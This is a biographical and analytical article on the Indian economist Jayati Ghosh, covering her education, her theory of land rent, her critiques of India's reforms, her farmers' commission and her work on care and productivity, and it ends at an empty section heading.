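# Jayati Ghosh: her career in economics and on international advisory bodies

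## Who is Jayati Ghosh, and how did she become an economist?

Jayati Ghosh (born 1955) is an Indian economist who specializes in development economics, the study of how poorer economies grow and change and who gains from it. She taught at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi from 1987 to 2020 and has been a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst since January 2021. For about two decades she also ran International Development Economics Associates (IDEAs), a network of heterodox economists led from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Heterodox economists work outside the neoclassical mainstream, in Marxist, post-Keynesian, feminist and other schools. Her UMass Amherst faculty profile, *Jayati Ghosh*, lists more than 200 scholarly articles and 20 books that she wrote or edited, along with advisory posts for governments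 in India, UN agencies and several international commissions.

Ghosh took a BA in sociology at Delhi University in 1975, then switched to economics for an MA at JNU in 1977. She went on to an MPhil (1979) and a PhD (1983) at the University of Cambridge, where she stayed as a research fellow at Darwin College. *A Life in Development Economics and Political Economy* (Ghosh and Morgan, 2022), a long published interview, gives this sequence. It fits what she told Pérez Caldentey and Torres, two economists at a UN regional commission, in July 2025 in *Assumptions, history and rent*. Some biographies differ. *Dr Jayati Ghosh*, a profile from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), places the MPhil at JNU. The summary box in a widely used online encyclopedia does too, and dates the thesis to 1984.

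Ghosh has consistently said that she left sociology because she wanted to know how societies work and where their hierarchies come from, and came to think that sociology stopped at the surface while the economy shaped what went on underneath. She could switch easily because JNU's entrance exam did not then require a degree in economics, she told Sampath (2020) in *Government doing exact opposite of what's needed to revive economy*. She took up political economy, which includes power, class, law and history in its explanations. In *Development for Whom?*, a 2017 interview, Ghosh said that she had never seen development economics as a separate branch, since economists had from the beginning studied how economies evolve. By 2025 she felt she had come full circle, believing that to understand an economy, one must also understand its society and politics.

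### JNU and Cambridge

JNU's economics department, the Centre for Economic Studies and Planning (CESP), had about eight teachers when Ghosh arrived. By her count, six had studied at Cambridge when Joan Robinson, Nicholas Kaldor and Richard Kahn were carrying on John Maynard Keynes's work there. Krishna Bharadwaj was a neo-Ricardian, a follower of Piero Sraffa, who had revived the older practice of explaining prices by the conditions of production. Amit Bhaduri was a post-Keynesian, who held that total spending determines how much an economy produces. Prabhat Patnaik worked in the Marxist tradition, and a group trained in the United States taught neoclassical general equilibrium, the theory of how a set of prices could balance every market at once. Ghosh remembers bitter fights, with "blood on the floor", but also that everyone engaged with the other schools.

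She concluded from listening to the fights that the schools differed less in their logic than in their assumptions. This led to the habit she now teaches her students. She told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that one should ask what a theory assumes, whether the assumption holds in the economy being studied, and how much of the argument depends on it. If the argument depends heavily on an assumption that does not hold, the theory is the wrong tool for that economy.

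Her standard example is trade theory. Many models of free trade assume full employment, so that a worker who loses a job to imports moves to another industry. Take the assumption away and the worker may simply be out of work, which changes the verdict on the policy. Such a model is a long way from India, where, by the figures in Ghosh and Morgan, around 90 per cent of workers are informal, meaning that they have no legal contract or social protection. (The average for the developing world is about 70 per cent.)

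In the World Economics Association's 2013 *Interview with Jayati Ghosh*, she accepted that theory needs abstraction and asked only that it keep the essence of the place under study. That leaves a good deal to judgement, because two economists can agree that an assumption is false and still disagree about how much it matters.

At JNU, Ghosh also learned to see economies as processes with a history, in which reversing a decision cannot undo the effects it has already set in motion. She picked up the habit of arguing about policy in public, too. Her teachers wrote regularly for the *Economic and Political Weekly*, a journal that published long research articles alongside current affairs and had legislators and civil servants among its readers. If a student merely added another refinement to a growth model, someone would ask what it meant for current policy.

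With teachers like these, she says, Cambridge was almost a foregone conclusion, and she applied nowhere else. The Inlaks Foundation's scholarship record, *Jayati Ghosh*, dates her award to 1978 and lists her college as Churchill. Robinson, Kaldor and Sraffa had retired but still came to seminars, while Frank Hahn led a strong neoclassical group.

Her two accounts of Cambridge differ somewhat. In 2022 she described many approaches "flourishing side by side", with lively debate across the schools. In 2025 she described people "siloed in their own worlds" and less argument than she had expected. She was recalling events from some forty years earlier, and in the 2025 interview she misremembers Richard Kahn as already dead in her student days, though he lived until 1989. In both accounts, she says that Cambridge had the reputation but JNU was more exciting and taught her more. She thinks JNU lacks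 fame because the economics profession takes economists less seriously when they work outside rich countries.

Ghosh thinks she learned most at Cambridge from other graduate students. They came mostly from Italy, Latin America and South Asia, and hardly any were from Britain. The Italians particularly impressed her by using Sraffa's theory, which she had thought was purely conceptual, to analyse actual economies.

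Her first supervisor was Suzy Paine, a specialist in development strategy who, according to Ghosh, also helped advise on Vietnam's *doi moi* reforms, which introduced markets under state control. Paine fell seriously ill with cancer in 1982, and Geoff Harcourt, who had just returned from Australia, took over together with Terry Byres of SOAS in London. Harcourt was a theorist and historian of economic thought, known for his writing on the Cambridge disputes about capital, and was fairly new to development. Byres studied peasant agriculture, which was much closer to the subject of the thesis. Ghosh says Harcourt knew a wide range of economists' ideas and understood how capitalist economies move as a whole. She speaks of him with great affection as a generous and very modest man.

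### Rent in North India

The thesis was called *Non-capitalist Land Rent: Theories and the Case of North India*. Ghosh published on the subject in 1985 and again in 1988. The 1988 article, *The Determination of Land Rent in a Non-capitalist Agriculture*, covers the period from 1860 to 1930, and its reference list dates the thesis to 1983. Ghosh was studying what determines how much a tenant pays for land. The two classic answers came from David Ricardo and Karl Marx, who both had English farming in mind.

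An invented example shows Ricardo's answer. Two plots each cost 100 rupees a season to farm, which covers wages, seed and the normal profit a farmer could earn in another business. The good plot yields 30 sacks of wheat and the poor plot 20. If the nearby town needs all 50 sacks, the price has to be at least 5 rupees a sack, or nobody will farm the poor plot. At that price the poor plot just covers its costs and pays no rent. The good plot brings in 150 rupees, 50 more than it costs. Its tenant cannot keep the extra 50, because other farmers would bid up the lease until the landlord received all of it as rent. The rent exists because good land is scarce, and its size depends on the difference between the plots. Fertility is one source of that difference, and *The Theory of Differential Rent*, a university teaching text, adds machinery, irrigation and credit.

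Marx accepted this as a partial explanation and called it differential rent. But he objected, in *Capital Vol. III Part VI*, that no landlord lets even the worst land for nothing. Suppose the owner of the poor plot refuses to let it for less than 20 rupees. Its 20 sacks must now bring in 120 rupees, so the price of wheat has to rise to 6 rupees a sack before anyone will farm the plot. If the town still buys all 50 sacks, every landlord gains.

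| | Good plot (30 sacks) | Poor plot (20 sacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including normal profit | 100 | 100 |
| Sales at 5 rupees a sack | 150 | 100 |
| Rent at 5 rupees | 50 | 0 |
| Sales at 6 rupees a sack | 180 | 120 |
| Rent at 6 rupees | 80 | 20 |

Total rent doubles from 50 to 100 rupees, though neither plot's fertility has changed. The additional rupee on each sack is absolute rent, which is income that an owner can extract by controlling a resource, even one that is not scarce. In Ricardo's case, the landlord collects a surplus that would exist anyway and would otherwise go to the farmer. In the second case, as Marx put it, "Landed property itself has created rent."

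Marxist economists still argue over whether absolute rent can last. Marx tied it to farming's heavy use of labour relative to machinery and materials, which in his theory put the value of crops above the price that would yield an average profit. *Marx, Jones, Rodbertus and the Theory of Absolute Rent* (2009) summarises the argument. In *Marx's Analysis of Ground-Rent* (2018), Basu found that the theory of rent does not need this condition. Basu's *A Reformulated Version of Marx's Theory of Ground-Rent* (2022) went further, showing that absolute rent in the model falls to zero once profit-maximising farmers choose how much capital to put into each plot. This result counts seriously against the concept, but it concerns capitalist farmers, whom Ghosh was not studying.

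Ghosh herself objected to two assumptions that Ricardo and Marx shared, that farmers cultivate only for profit and that capital moves freely between farming and other business. Rent can be calculated as what remains after wages and normal profit only if these assumptions hold. A household that grows food to eat and has no other business to go to cannot leave a bad lease the way an English capitalist farmer could. Ghosh wrote in her article that the assumptions "do not apply to the majority of agrarian systems historically known."

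So she studied what determined rents in colonial North India and, in her thesis, in one Indian state after independence as well. Supply and demand for land explained only part of it. Rents also depended on patterns of landownership and on sub-infeudation, the passing of land rights down a chain of intermediaries who each take a share. Custom and social standing affected how hard landlords and tenants could bargain. Physiological limits mattered too, presumably set by what a family had to keep in order to live. The state supported the landlord's position, having granted the property rights. Ghosh later found the same idea in Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who argued that markets are embedded in social relations and that land is not naturally a commodity.

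Looking back in 2025, Ghosh said she had really found Marx's absolute rent. She uses the term more loosely than Marx did, for a surplus that comes from legal control instead of scarcity. Marx did not consider a payment out of a tenant's normal wages or normal profit to be rent in the proper sense, and much of what a poor peasant hands over may be such a payment. The looser sense suits the Indian material, where the English categories of wage, profit and rent are hard to separate, but it means evidence from North India cannot settle the dispute about Marx's own theory.

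She has also had second thoughts about the end of the 1988 article, where some forces push rents up and others push them down, which implies a rough balance over time. She told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that she would now be more cautious, having seen extremes of control that she did not anticipate forty years ago. After the doctorate she moved to international finance and the foreign debts of developing countries, and she returned to rent only decades later, to describe the behaviour of large firms. The Darwin fellowship lasted nearly two years by her own account. She then worked for India's Planning Commission in 1985 and 1986 before going back to JNU to teach.

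### How she describes her approach

Ghosh says that for many years her main guides to capitalist economies were Marx, Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, and that she turned to Lenin and Rosa Luxemburg to understand why some countries develop and others do not. In *Interview with Jayati Ghosh*, early in 2020, she still called herself broadly a "Marxian/post Keynesian political economist", as well as a feminist and a socialist, but told Polychroniou that she was increasingly wary of pigeonholes and had wasted too much of her youth debating the correct reading of Marx. Two years later, the description in Ghosh and Morgan was "a socialist feminist economist" with "a broadly Kaleckian macroeconomic approach".

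Ghosh uses "feminist economics" to mean a way of looking at the whole economy, rather than a specialism alongside trade or finance. Her argument again applies the JNU test. Introductory textbooks assume that people trade off leisure against paid work for personal gain. If people behaved like that, nobody would look after a child or a sick parent without pay, yet every society depends on such work and women do most of it.

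Kalecki's central idea is that investment determines saving, not the reverse. When firms invest more, output and incomes rise until people save enough to match the investment. In his model, workers spend what they earn, while capitalists invest and buy luxuries. Large firms set prices by adding a mark-up to their costs, and the mark-up depends on how concentrated the industry is and how well workers can bargain. Power in the market therefore affects both how income is divided and how much an economy produces.

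If capitalists spend half their profits on consumption and wages make up 60 per cent of national income, each rupee of investment supports 5 rupees of income, which is 1 divided by (0.4 × 0.5). If the wage share falls to 50 per cent, each rupee of investment supports only 4 rupees of income.

Ghosh values Kalecki for seeing that more spending may not cure unemployment in a country like India. In a rich economy, people are out of work because there is too little spending, and a government can fix that by borrowing and spending. A poor economy may not have enough machines to employ everybody or enough food to meet the extra demand, so more spending just pushes up prices. The task then is to add productive capacity and finance it without inflation or a balance of payments deficit.

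By July 2025 Ghosh no longer claimed to belong to any one school of economics. She told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that she was not sure which school she belonged to, and that disputes over what Marx had said on some page of volume three of *Capital* now bored her. She was "happy to be a magpie", taking from any school whatever helped to explain the economy she was studying.

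## What did she do at Jawaharlal Nehru University, and with C.P. Chandrasekhar?

In March 1987, Ghosh became an assistant professor at CESP, where she had taken her MA. She became an associate professor in December 1990 and a full professor in 1998, and by 2004 she was chairing the department. JNU requires its professors to retire at 65, so she left at the end of September 2020. According to her curriculum vitae, she supervised 34 doctoral theses and 45 MPhil dissertations.

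Ghosh began writing with some of the teachers whose quarrels had shaped her as a student. In 1991 she and Prabhat Patnaik published a theoretical article on how a colony can lose its industry even without an import surplus. In 1992 she published a chapter on poverty and employment, written with Krishna Bharadwaj.

By then she had moved from studying land rent to studying the debts of developing countries, the subject of her postdoctoral work, and had published a study of Zaire's debt in 1986. At JNU she went on to study India's trade policy, exchange rates and capital flows. She also studied how structural adjustment affected employment, including women's. Structural adjustment refers to the spending cuts and market reforms that international lenders ask of governments in financial difficulty.

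### The partnership with Chandrasekhar

C.P. Chandrasekhar was also a professor at CESP. Their earliest joint article on Ghosh's CV, from 1993, is a comment on India's fiscal and adjustment strategies. Since 1997 the two have written Macroscan, a fortnightly column on macroeconomic issues in the newspaper BusinessLine, and in 2006 they collected the columns from 1998 to 2005 in two volumes. Ghosh also wrote her own columns, including one in the magazine Frontline from 1993 to 2019, and was the Times of India's Western music critic for ten years.

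In 2000 she became a founding trustee of the Economic Research Foundation in New Delhi, a non-profit trust that does and publicises what its founders call progressive economics. The foundation runs the website that archives Macroscan and the site of IDEAs, the international network that Chandrasekhar also helped build.

### The East Asian crisis

In September 1996 Ghosh, Chandrasekhar and Abhijit Sen published an article in which they asked whether South-East Asia's economy was a miracle or a meltdown. Ten months later Thailand's currency collapsed, and the panic spread to Indonesia, South Korea and other countries. *Crisis as Conquest* (2001), the first book by Ghosh and Chandrasekhar, is a short tract that draws lessons for India from that crisis. Frontline's review, *The economics of a crisis* (2001), is sympathetic but searching and follows the book's argument closely.

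Ghosh and Chandrasekhar traced the trouble to exports. Too many Asian countries were selling the same goods, mainly electronics, and in 1996 their export growth fell sharply. Their import bills stayed high because electronics factories bought many components abroad and governments that had liberalised trade could no longer easily restrict consumer imports. Foreign owners were also taking profits out. These countries therefore ran current account deficits, meaning they paid more to the rest of the world than they earned from it, and they needed foreign capital to cover the gap. They had opened their financial markets to attract it, with encouragement from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Once the deficits widened, investors panicked and sold the currencies.

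Private companies were deep in debt, which made the capital flight devastating. A firm that borrows 1 million dollars when a dollar costs 25 units of local currency owes 25 million units. If the currency then loses half its value, the firm owes 50 million, though its sales at home have not changed.

Ghosh and Chandrasekhar blamed the IMF for making the crisis worse. It demanded higher taxes, budget surpluses and tight money, and it opposed any controls that might have slowed capital flight. Firms went bankrupt or sold out cheaply to foreigners, and there were more mergers and acquisitions in crisis-hit Asia in 1998 and 1999 than ever before. The "conquest" of the title refers to takeovers such as American car companies buying their Korean rivals. IDEAs (2002) quotes Ghosh and Chandrasekhar attributing the period's slow growth and volatility to "an almost addictive dependence on capital mobility".

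Frontline's reviewers accepted most of this but found the link between exports and financial opening too neat. South Korea had pursued export-led growth for some 20 years before it liberalised finance, while Thailand had done so for only three. The severe deficits also appeared after liberalisation had brought in five to ten times as much capital as before. On that evidence, the inflows did much to create the deficits they were supposed to cover. This weakens the book's account of why governments liberalised finance but strengthens the case against doing so.

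The reviewers looked to politics for the missing explanation. In Thailand, technocrats and rising businessmen had wanted financial liberalisation as a way around the old business oligopolies. The reviewers similarly asked who would support the book's programme for India. The book advised India to steer credit to chosen export industries, as South Korea and Taiwan had done, delay financial liberalisation, redistribute land, and keep import controls and public food distribution for the time being. Leaving that question unanswered is awkward because Ghosh insists that economics must deal with power.

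### The dispute over India's reforms

In 1991 India was running out of the foreign exchange it needed to pay for imports and service its debts. The government devalued the rupee in July, then cut import controls and tariffs, deregulated domestic investment and gradually admitted more foreign capital. In *The Market That Failed* (2002, second edition 2004), Ghosh and Chandrasekhar asked whether these reforms had delivered what their supporters promised. *The Contentious Legacy of Dr Manmohan Singh*, an essay on the finance minister of the time, argues that India had only a balance of payments crisis in 1991, not a deep economic one. It draws on the book for evidence that much of the real economy was in better shape that year than in the late 1980s.

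The reformers had expected faster growth, more jobs and less poverty. *Market failure*, a favourable 2002 review, gives the growth rates that the authors compare with these expectations.

| Average growth, per cent a year | 1985-86 to 1989-90 | 1991-92 to 1994-95 | 1995-96 to 1999-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sector (mainly farming) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.95 |
| Secondary sector (mainly industry) | 8.66 | 8.04 | 4.99 |

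Services grew by about 8.7 per cent a year in the 1980s but by only 6.9 per cent in the following decade. Employment growth slowed more sharply. Rural employment grew by 2.03 per cent a year between 1987-88 and 1993-94, but by only 0.66 per cent a year from then until 1999-2000. That was the lowest rate since independence and less than half the growth rate of the labour force. Urban job growth fell from 3.39 to 2.27 per cent.

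Ghosh and Chandrasekhar, who had read Kalecki, focused their explanation on investment. To reduce its deficit, the government cut public investment and rural development spending, and rural credit also shrank. Private firms were supposed to make up the difference, but investment rose only from 21.7 per cent of national output in the 1980s to 24.5 per cent in the 1990s, and after peaking in 1995-96 it fell back to about 23 per cent.

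The grain available per person fell from 510 grams a day in 1991 to 458 in 2000, even as unsold government stocks grew to 62 million tonnes by the end of 2001. The government could have paid workers with this grain to build rural roads and irrigation, but it was unwilling to let the deficit rise.

The book's claim about poverty is less secure. A change of definitions made the 1999-2000 survey hard to compare with earlier ones, so the authors compared 1993-94 with the first half of 1998 and found that rural poverty had risen. Half a year of data is thin evidence for a claim about a decade. The employment result also depends on the dates. Bhalla and Das (2005), reviewing the critics' claims, put total job growth at 2.3 per cent a year from 1980 to 1991 and 1.9 per cent from 1991 to 2003, which is still a slowdown, but a mild one.

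Montek Singh Ahluwalia, who became deputy chairman of India's Planning Commission in 2004, argued the opposing case in ThePrint during the pandemic. He credited the reforms with making India one of the fastest-growing emerging economies and pointed to a large fall in the number of people below the poverty line between 2004 and 2011. *Get people back to work*, a ThePrint column for the reforms' thirtieth anniversary, adds that India's share of the world economy rose from 1.1 to 3.3 per cent in three decades, which means India's economy outgrew the world's by about 3.7 per cent a year on average.

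It is harder to say how much of this growth the reforms caused. Williamson and Zagha (2002), in *From the Hindu Rate of Growth to the Hindu Rate of Reform*, date the big acceleration to about a decade before 1991, after average growth of 2.4 per cent in the 1970s. Sabnavis (2021), in *Where reforms didn't deliver*, puts average growth at 5.6 per cent a year in the 1980s and 5.8 per cent in the three decades after 1991. Compounded over 30 years, the difference makes the economy only about 6 per cent larger. But the comparison assumes that India could have kept growing at its 1980s pace, and by the end of that decade the country could not cover its foreign payments. Much of the dispute is about whether milder measures would have fixed that, which average growth rates cannot show.

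Ghosh has changed her view on growth. In 2021, The Quint notes, the newspaper Mint ran opposing columns by her and Ahluwalia. In hers, *The Neoliberal Reforms of 1991 didn't Work as Claimed*, she accepts that incomes rose faster after 1991 and that poverty probably fell, though changes in the official method make it hard to tell. The 2002 book had found that growth was no higher than in the 1980s, but it came out just before India's boom, and the finding no longer held by the end of the decade.

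She later argued that the growth went to the wrong people. The government gave large companies tax breaks and cheap access to land and minerals, hoping they would invest and hire. The companies kept asking for more, she wrote, while employment stagnated and then fell from 2011, and most workers stayed in badly paid informal jobs. She therefore regards inequality as built into the strategy.

She also compared India with other countries on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and education. India's score rose from 0.433 in 1991 to 0.645 in 2019, but its rank fell from 114th to 131st. Ghosh acknowledged that the rank fell partly because the index covered more countries by 2019.

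A Frontline article, also from 2021, disputes the success stories credited to the reforms. Indian drug companies grew because patent law protected only the process for making a drug, so they could copy a drug by using a different process. Software firms hired graduates of public institutes and had a tax holiday for two decades. Car makers had to buy a rising share of their parts in India, which created a large components industry. The car example only partly supports the critics, since the industry grew rapidly only when the government lifted licensing limits and let foreign firms in. The article acknowledges that some deregulation was necessary in the car industry and in aviation.

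The critics' evidence on jobs has held up much better than their evidence on growth. Manufacturing made up 15 to 18 per cent of output between 1980 and 2010 but only 12 to 13 per cent around 2020, according to the Frontline article. The anniversary column in ThePrint, which does not oppose the reforms themselves, calls employment "an area of failure". Economists were still arguing over the basic data on poverty in 2024, as a Carnegie Endowment reading list shows.

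Ghosh and Chandrasekhar have continued to write books in response to events. They and Patnaik wrote *Demonetisation Decoded* (2017), on the government's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes in November 2016. In a journal article that year, the pair called the accompanying push towards cashless payment "dubious". They and Vikas Rawal, another colleague from IDEAs, edited *When Governments Fail* (2021), on the pandemic and its aftermath.

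### IDEAs

Jomo Kwame Sundaram, a Malaysian development economist who was later a UN assistant secretary-general, had the idea for the network. He wanted economists from developing countries to talk to one another directly. Ghosh told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that Indian and African economists typically met at Northern conferences or read each other in Northern journals, if they came across each other at all. This gave Northern editors and funders a large say in which questions both groups worked on. Ghosh was the network's executive secretary from 2002 to 2021.

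Members of IDEAs only had to have concluded that mainstream economics was not much use for their purposes; they did not have to be Marxists or Keynesians. The organisers soon found that many younger economists had never encountered basic Keynesian, Kaleckian or development theory, which Ghosh calls a "de-skilling". So IDEAs began holding workshops for them, and later research conferences where they could meet established scholars. It held these events in different developing countries, and some were for legislators, policymakers and activists. It also ran joint research projects without a Northern institution in charge, according to Ghosh and Morgan (2022).

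The same concern motivated the *Elgar Handbook of Alternative Theories of Economic Development* (2016), which Ghosh edited with Erik Reinert and Rainer Kattel. It covers economic thought from Ming China, Ottoman Turkey and ancient India, and includes work by many economists based outside the North.

IDEAs has continued since she stopped running it and now has a Latin American branch. She says it is "scaling greater heights" and that she is thankful to be out of it, because two decades of organising exhausted her. Most recorded opinions of its value come from people involved in it, including Pérez Caldentey, who has helped with many of its workshops.

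### Work for Indian governments

In 2004 the new government of Andhra Pradesh asked Ghosh to find out why so many of the state's farmers were killing themselves. She chaired a 13-member Commission on Farmers' Welfare, which had two months to report, according to Jafri (2004). Its members included the economists Madhura Swaminathan and Mahendra Dev, and IDEAs names Utsa Patnaik as the commission's adviser. They travelled to the worst-hit areas. In *Despair And Determination In Anantapur*, Ghosh (2004) described expecting an "emotionally draining visit" to one of the poorest districts in South India.

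She presented the report on 11 December 2004. Down To Earth's *Andhra farmers' suicides result of government policies* records that she blamed both the national and the state government. The Commission on Farmers' Welfare held that a decade of public policy had caused most of the crisis by exposing farmers to volatile world prices while cutting public spending and letting rural institutions collapse.

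Debt was the most immediate cause of distress. Many cultivators were tenants without papers, so banks would not lend to them. The state's advisory service for farmers had almost ceased to function, so they relied on the local dealer for advice as well as for seed and pesticide on credit. Some of the seed was fake. Many had drilled costly wells because canals and village reservoirs had failed. If the rains failed or prices fell, they could not repay their loans. Medical bills pushed many further into debt.

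The commission therefore wanted officials to register every actual cultivator within three months. If a landlord denied that someone was a tenant, the landlord would have to prove it. The commission also proposed cutting interest on crop loans to 6 per cent. Business Standard's *Panel asks govt to up public expenditure on agriculture* reported its plan for old debts, under which banks would write off any accumulated interest above the original loan. A farmer who had borrowed 10,000 rupees could therefore never owe more than 20,000. This could help only people with bank loans, which is why registering tenants was so important.

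Other recommendations included:

- restoring village reservoirs and regulating the use of groundwater;
- more research on crops for dry land, and a revived advisory service;
- a fund to stabilise crop prices, and import tariffs that would rise when world prices fell;
- at least 100 days of paid work a year for rural workers, guaranteed by law;
- raising public spending on agriculture and related activities to 5 per cent of the state's output.

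The state government said it had carried out most of the recommendations. In September 2006 the agriculture minister said it had implemented 129 of 170, including lower interest rates and changes to crop marketing, according to Oneindia's *Govt implementing Jayati Ghosh recommendations* (2006). Two months later an official release, carried in Oneindia's *AP Govt implements Jayati Ghosh Panel recommenditions* (2006), put the total at 176, of which the government had rejected six and referred nine to the national government, the central bank and the national farm bank. The release also reported that farm suicides had fallen from 416 in August to October 2004 to 13 in May to July 2006.

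These figures may mislead because they all come from the government whose performance they measure, and the suicide count compares different seasons. A tally also gives a minor administrative change the same weight as the registration of tenants. Tenancy was the commission's first priority for land, but in late 2006 the chief minister was still sending officials to West Bengal to study how that state handled it.

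The national government launched an employment guarantee on 2 February 2006, according to the Government of India's budget speech that year, but it was carrying out its own coalition's programme, so the commission deserves little of the credit. Ghosh's CV lists a research project a few months later on how the scheme was working in Andhra Pradesh and three other states. After Andhra Pradesh split in two, she criticised both successor governments for courting business and neglecting farming, in The Hans India's *Neglect of farm sector detrimental* (2016).

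Ghosh was also principal author of the *West Bengal Human Development Report 2004*, which won a UN Development Programme award for excellence in analysis. From 2005 to 2009 she sat on the National Knowledge Commission, which advised the prime minister. During that time she published a defence of caste-based quotas in higher education. She served on Planning Commission committees on labour and education, and later on Tripura's state planning board.

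## Why did she move to Massachusetts, and what has she worked on since?

In March 2020, the Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst welcomed Ghosh in Polychroniou's *Interview with Professor Jayati Ghosh* (2020), six months before she had to leave JNU under its retirement rule. She said she had long admired the work of PERI's co-directors, Robert Pollin and Gerald Epstein, and of their colleagues, many of whom she knew personally. She thought they combined convincing theory with careful evidence and understood how power relations between countries shape economies.

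In the same interview she described a government campaign against JNU. She said pliant media had vilified the university and national funding for higher education had fallen from 0.6 per cent of GDP in 2013-14 to 0.2 per cent in 2018-19. She did not give this as a reason for leaving. When Morgan asked two years later why she had moved, she mentioned only the retirement age.

She began teaching at Amherst in January 2021 and is also a research associate at PERI, according to the institute's profile of her. In Ghosh and Morgan, she said she was keeping all her links with India and planned to spend a significant amount of time there. In 2023 the Agricultural and Applied Economics Association gave her its John Kenneth Galbraith Award, and the International Economic Association made her a fellow. She was still writing with Chandrasekhar in February 2026, when they published an article on the Indian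 finance ministry's latest economic survey.

### The pandemic in India

After *When Governments Fail*, Ghosh wrote a book of her own, *The Making of a Catastrophe: Covid-19 and the Indian Economy* (2022). In Ghosh and Morgan, she summarizes it as arguing that Covid-19 was India's worst health calamity in at least a century, but that the government's actions and inaction caused much of the economic damage.

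The government imposed the first national lockdown suddenly and without planning, and India's informal workers lost their earnings, with little or no compensation. For some months the government gave free grain to people with ration cards, but this left out at least 100 million people who needed it. The government also kept schools closed for longer than almost any other country. Real wages fell while a few large companies with ties to the government prospered. Ghosh thought India might need a decade to recover.

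Informal employment made the slump deeper as well as crueller. In a rich country, workers who lose formal jobs usually receive unemployment benefit, so their spending falls by less than their lost wages. Most Indian workers had nothing comparable. Most other governments made up for some of the lost spending by spending more themselves, but India's government was very cautious about doing so.

Ghosh argued in an earlier essay on global inequality that governments in poorer countries were cautious because they had foreign debts to service and feared credit downgrades and capital flight. To the extent that this applied to India, it partly excuses the government's caution, but not its imposing a lockdown without planning.

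### Women's work and unpaid care

In 2009 Ghosh published *Never Done and Poorly Paid*, on women's work in globalising India. At Amherst she returned to the subject with an edited volume, *Informal Women Workers in the Global South* (2021). One of its main conclusions is that bringing informal businesses and workers under formal rules can harm women, even when governments mean well, if the rules ignore the different conditions in which women work. For example, if a government requires garment firms to employ people for fixed hours at a registered workshop, a woman who sews at home between looking after a baby and fetching water may lose her work, while a man in the same trade gains a contract.

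Ghosh objects that the self-interested worker of the textbooks would never do unpaid care. When she spoke to Pérez Caldentey and Torres, she considered the possible reply that some people enjoy caring for others, and answered that people do a great deal of care work without enjoying it.

Ghosh's argument refutes the introductory version of the theory but not every version. A father may hate getting up at night and still want his child to be well, and an economist can include the child's welfare among the things he values. But if this broader theory can explain any amount of care by parents' preferences, it does not explain why women do so much more of it than men.

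The difference in India is very large. Ghosh cites a time-use survey of people aged 15 to 59.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share in paid employment | 69% | 20% |
| Share doing any unpaid work | 49% | 94% |
| Minutes of unpaid work a day, among those who did any | 151 | 388 |

Men averaged about 74 minutes of unpaid work a day and women about 365, counting those who did none. Unpaid work includes care, cooking and cleaning, as well as growing vegetables, raising poultry and helping on the family farm. Two in five of the women who did unpaid work had to collect water.

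Ghosh thinks all this work subsidises the paid economy, since employers would otherwise have to pay wages high enough for workers to buy the same services. It also holds down women's pay, because care jobs pay badly when so much care is available free. Men who take those jobs earn less too. Governments also benefit, because they can cut a health or childcare service knowing that women at home will fill the gap. Ghosh therefore rejects the usual description of such policies as gender-blind and calls them "gender-exploitative".

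### The critique of productivity

Unpaid work also led Ghosh to doubt measures of productivity, which are among the most common in economics. She gave a lecture on the subject in January 2021, the month she joined Amherst, and published the lecture in 2022 as *What Do We Really Know about Productivity Differentials across Countries*.

Economists usually measure a country's labour productivity by dividing its GDP, the value of its public services and everything it produces for sale, by the number of people employed. Ghosh gives a fair account of the strong case for this measure. If the same people can produce more, a country can consume more without anyone working harder. Over long periods, output per worker rises closely with income per person, so most economists regard raising productivity as the main route out of poverty. The World Bank also uses labour productivity as a guide to whether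 an economy can sustain decent jobs.

Ghosh objects to both parts of the fraction. GDP values work at its market price, so well-paid work counts for more than useful work that pays less. Since changes to the international accounting rules in 1993 and 2008, GDP has also included the fees that financial firms charge. Ghosh told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that, by this measure, the most productive workers on the planet are probably investment bankers and hedge fund managers, while someone caring for a parent at home produces nothing.

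The number of workers is just as awkward, because it leaves out everyone who works without pay. Suppose nine people in a village each produce goods worth 100 rupees a day, and a tenth, a woman who weaves baskets, produces 20 rupees' worth. Output per worker is 920 divided by 10, or 92 rupees. If she gives up the baskets to nurse a relative, output per worker rises to 900 divided by 9, or 100 rupees. Measured productivity rises by almost 9 per cent, although nobody is producing more and she may be working longer hours.

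Ghosh found this happening across India. Between 2011 and 2017, the number of employed men rose from 338.5 to 351 million, while the number of employed women fell from 123.8 to 101.5 million. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent over the same period, according to World Bank figures, but the fall in women's employment can explain only a small part of that rise. Even if all 22.3 million women had kept their jobs and added nothing to GDP, output per worker would still have risen by about 37 per cent. Ghosh's figures are much better evidence that women were losing paid work than that India's productivity growth was an illusion.

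She also criticises the use of purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices, to compare countries. In 2019 the average American worker produced 18 times as much as the average Indian worker at market exchange rates, but only 6 times as much at purchasing power parity. A haircut costs far less in Delhi than in Boston, so the adjustment raises India's measured output. Ghosh points out that the haircut is cheap because the barber is poor, so the adjustment turns low pay into a statistical advantage. This is a good reason not to treat the adjusted figure as a measure of the barber's living standard. It is a weaker objection to using the figure to compare output, since a haircut in Delhi is the same service as one in Boston.

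Services raise a further problem, because the quality of the work often depends on how much time people spend on it. In July 2025, Ghosh asked Pérez Caldentey and Torres whether it was better for a waiter to serve 20 tables than 10. The restaurant would record twice the output per waiter, but customers would wait longer for their food and the waiter would be exhausted. She asked the same about a nurse with 100 patients and a teacher with 200 students.

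The measure can be defended reasonably well for restaurants, where customers who dislike the service will pay less or eat elsewhere, so the value of output will not really double. That defence fails for public hospitals and schools, where there is no price to fall, so statisticians would need another way to measure quality. Ghosh thinks that counting the people served per care worker is often downright misleading.

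She does not want to abandon the idea entirely. In the same conversation she accepted that developing countries "do need to increase output per worker" so that incomes can rise. In March 2020 she had said that one of India's main failures was not moving enough people out of low-productivity farming, which employed over half the workforce and produced less than 15 per cent of GDP. That judgement requires some comparison of output per worker. She therefore objects mainly to treating productivity growth as a goal in itself, especially in care. She admitted in the article that she had offered more criticism than solutions.

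### Rent-driven capitalism

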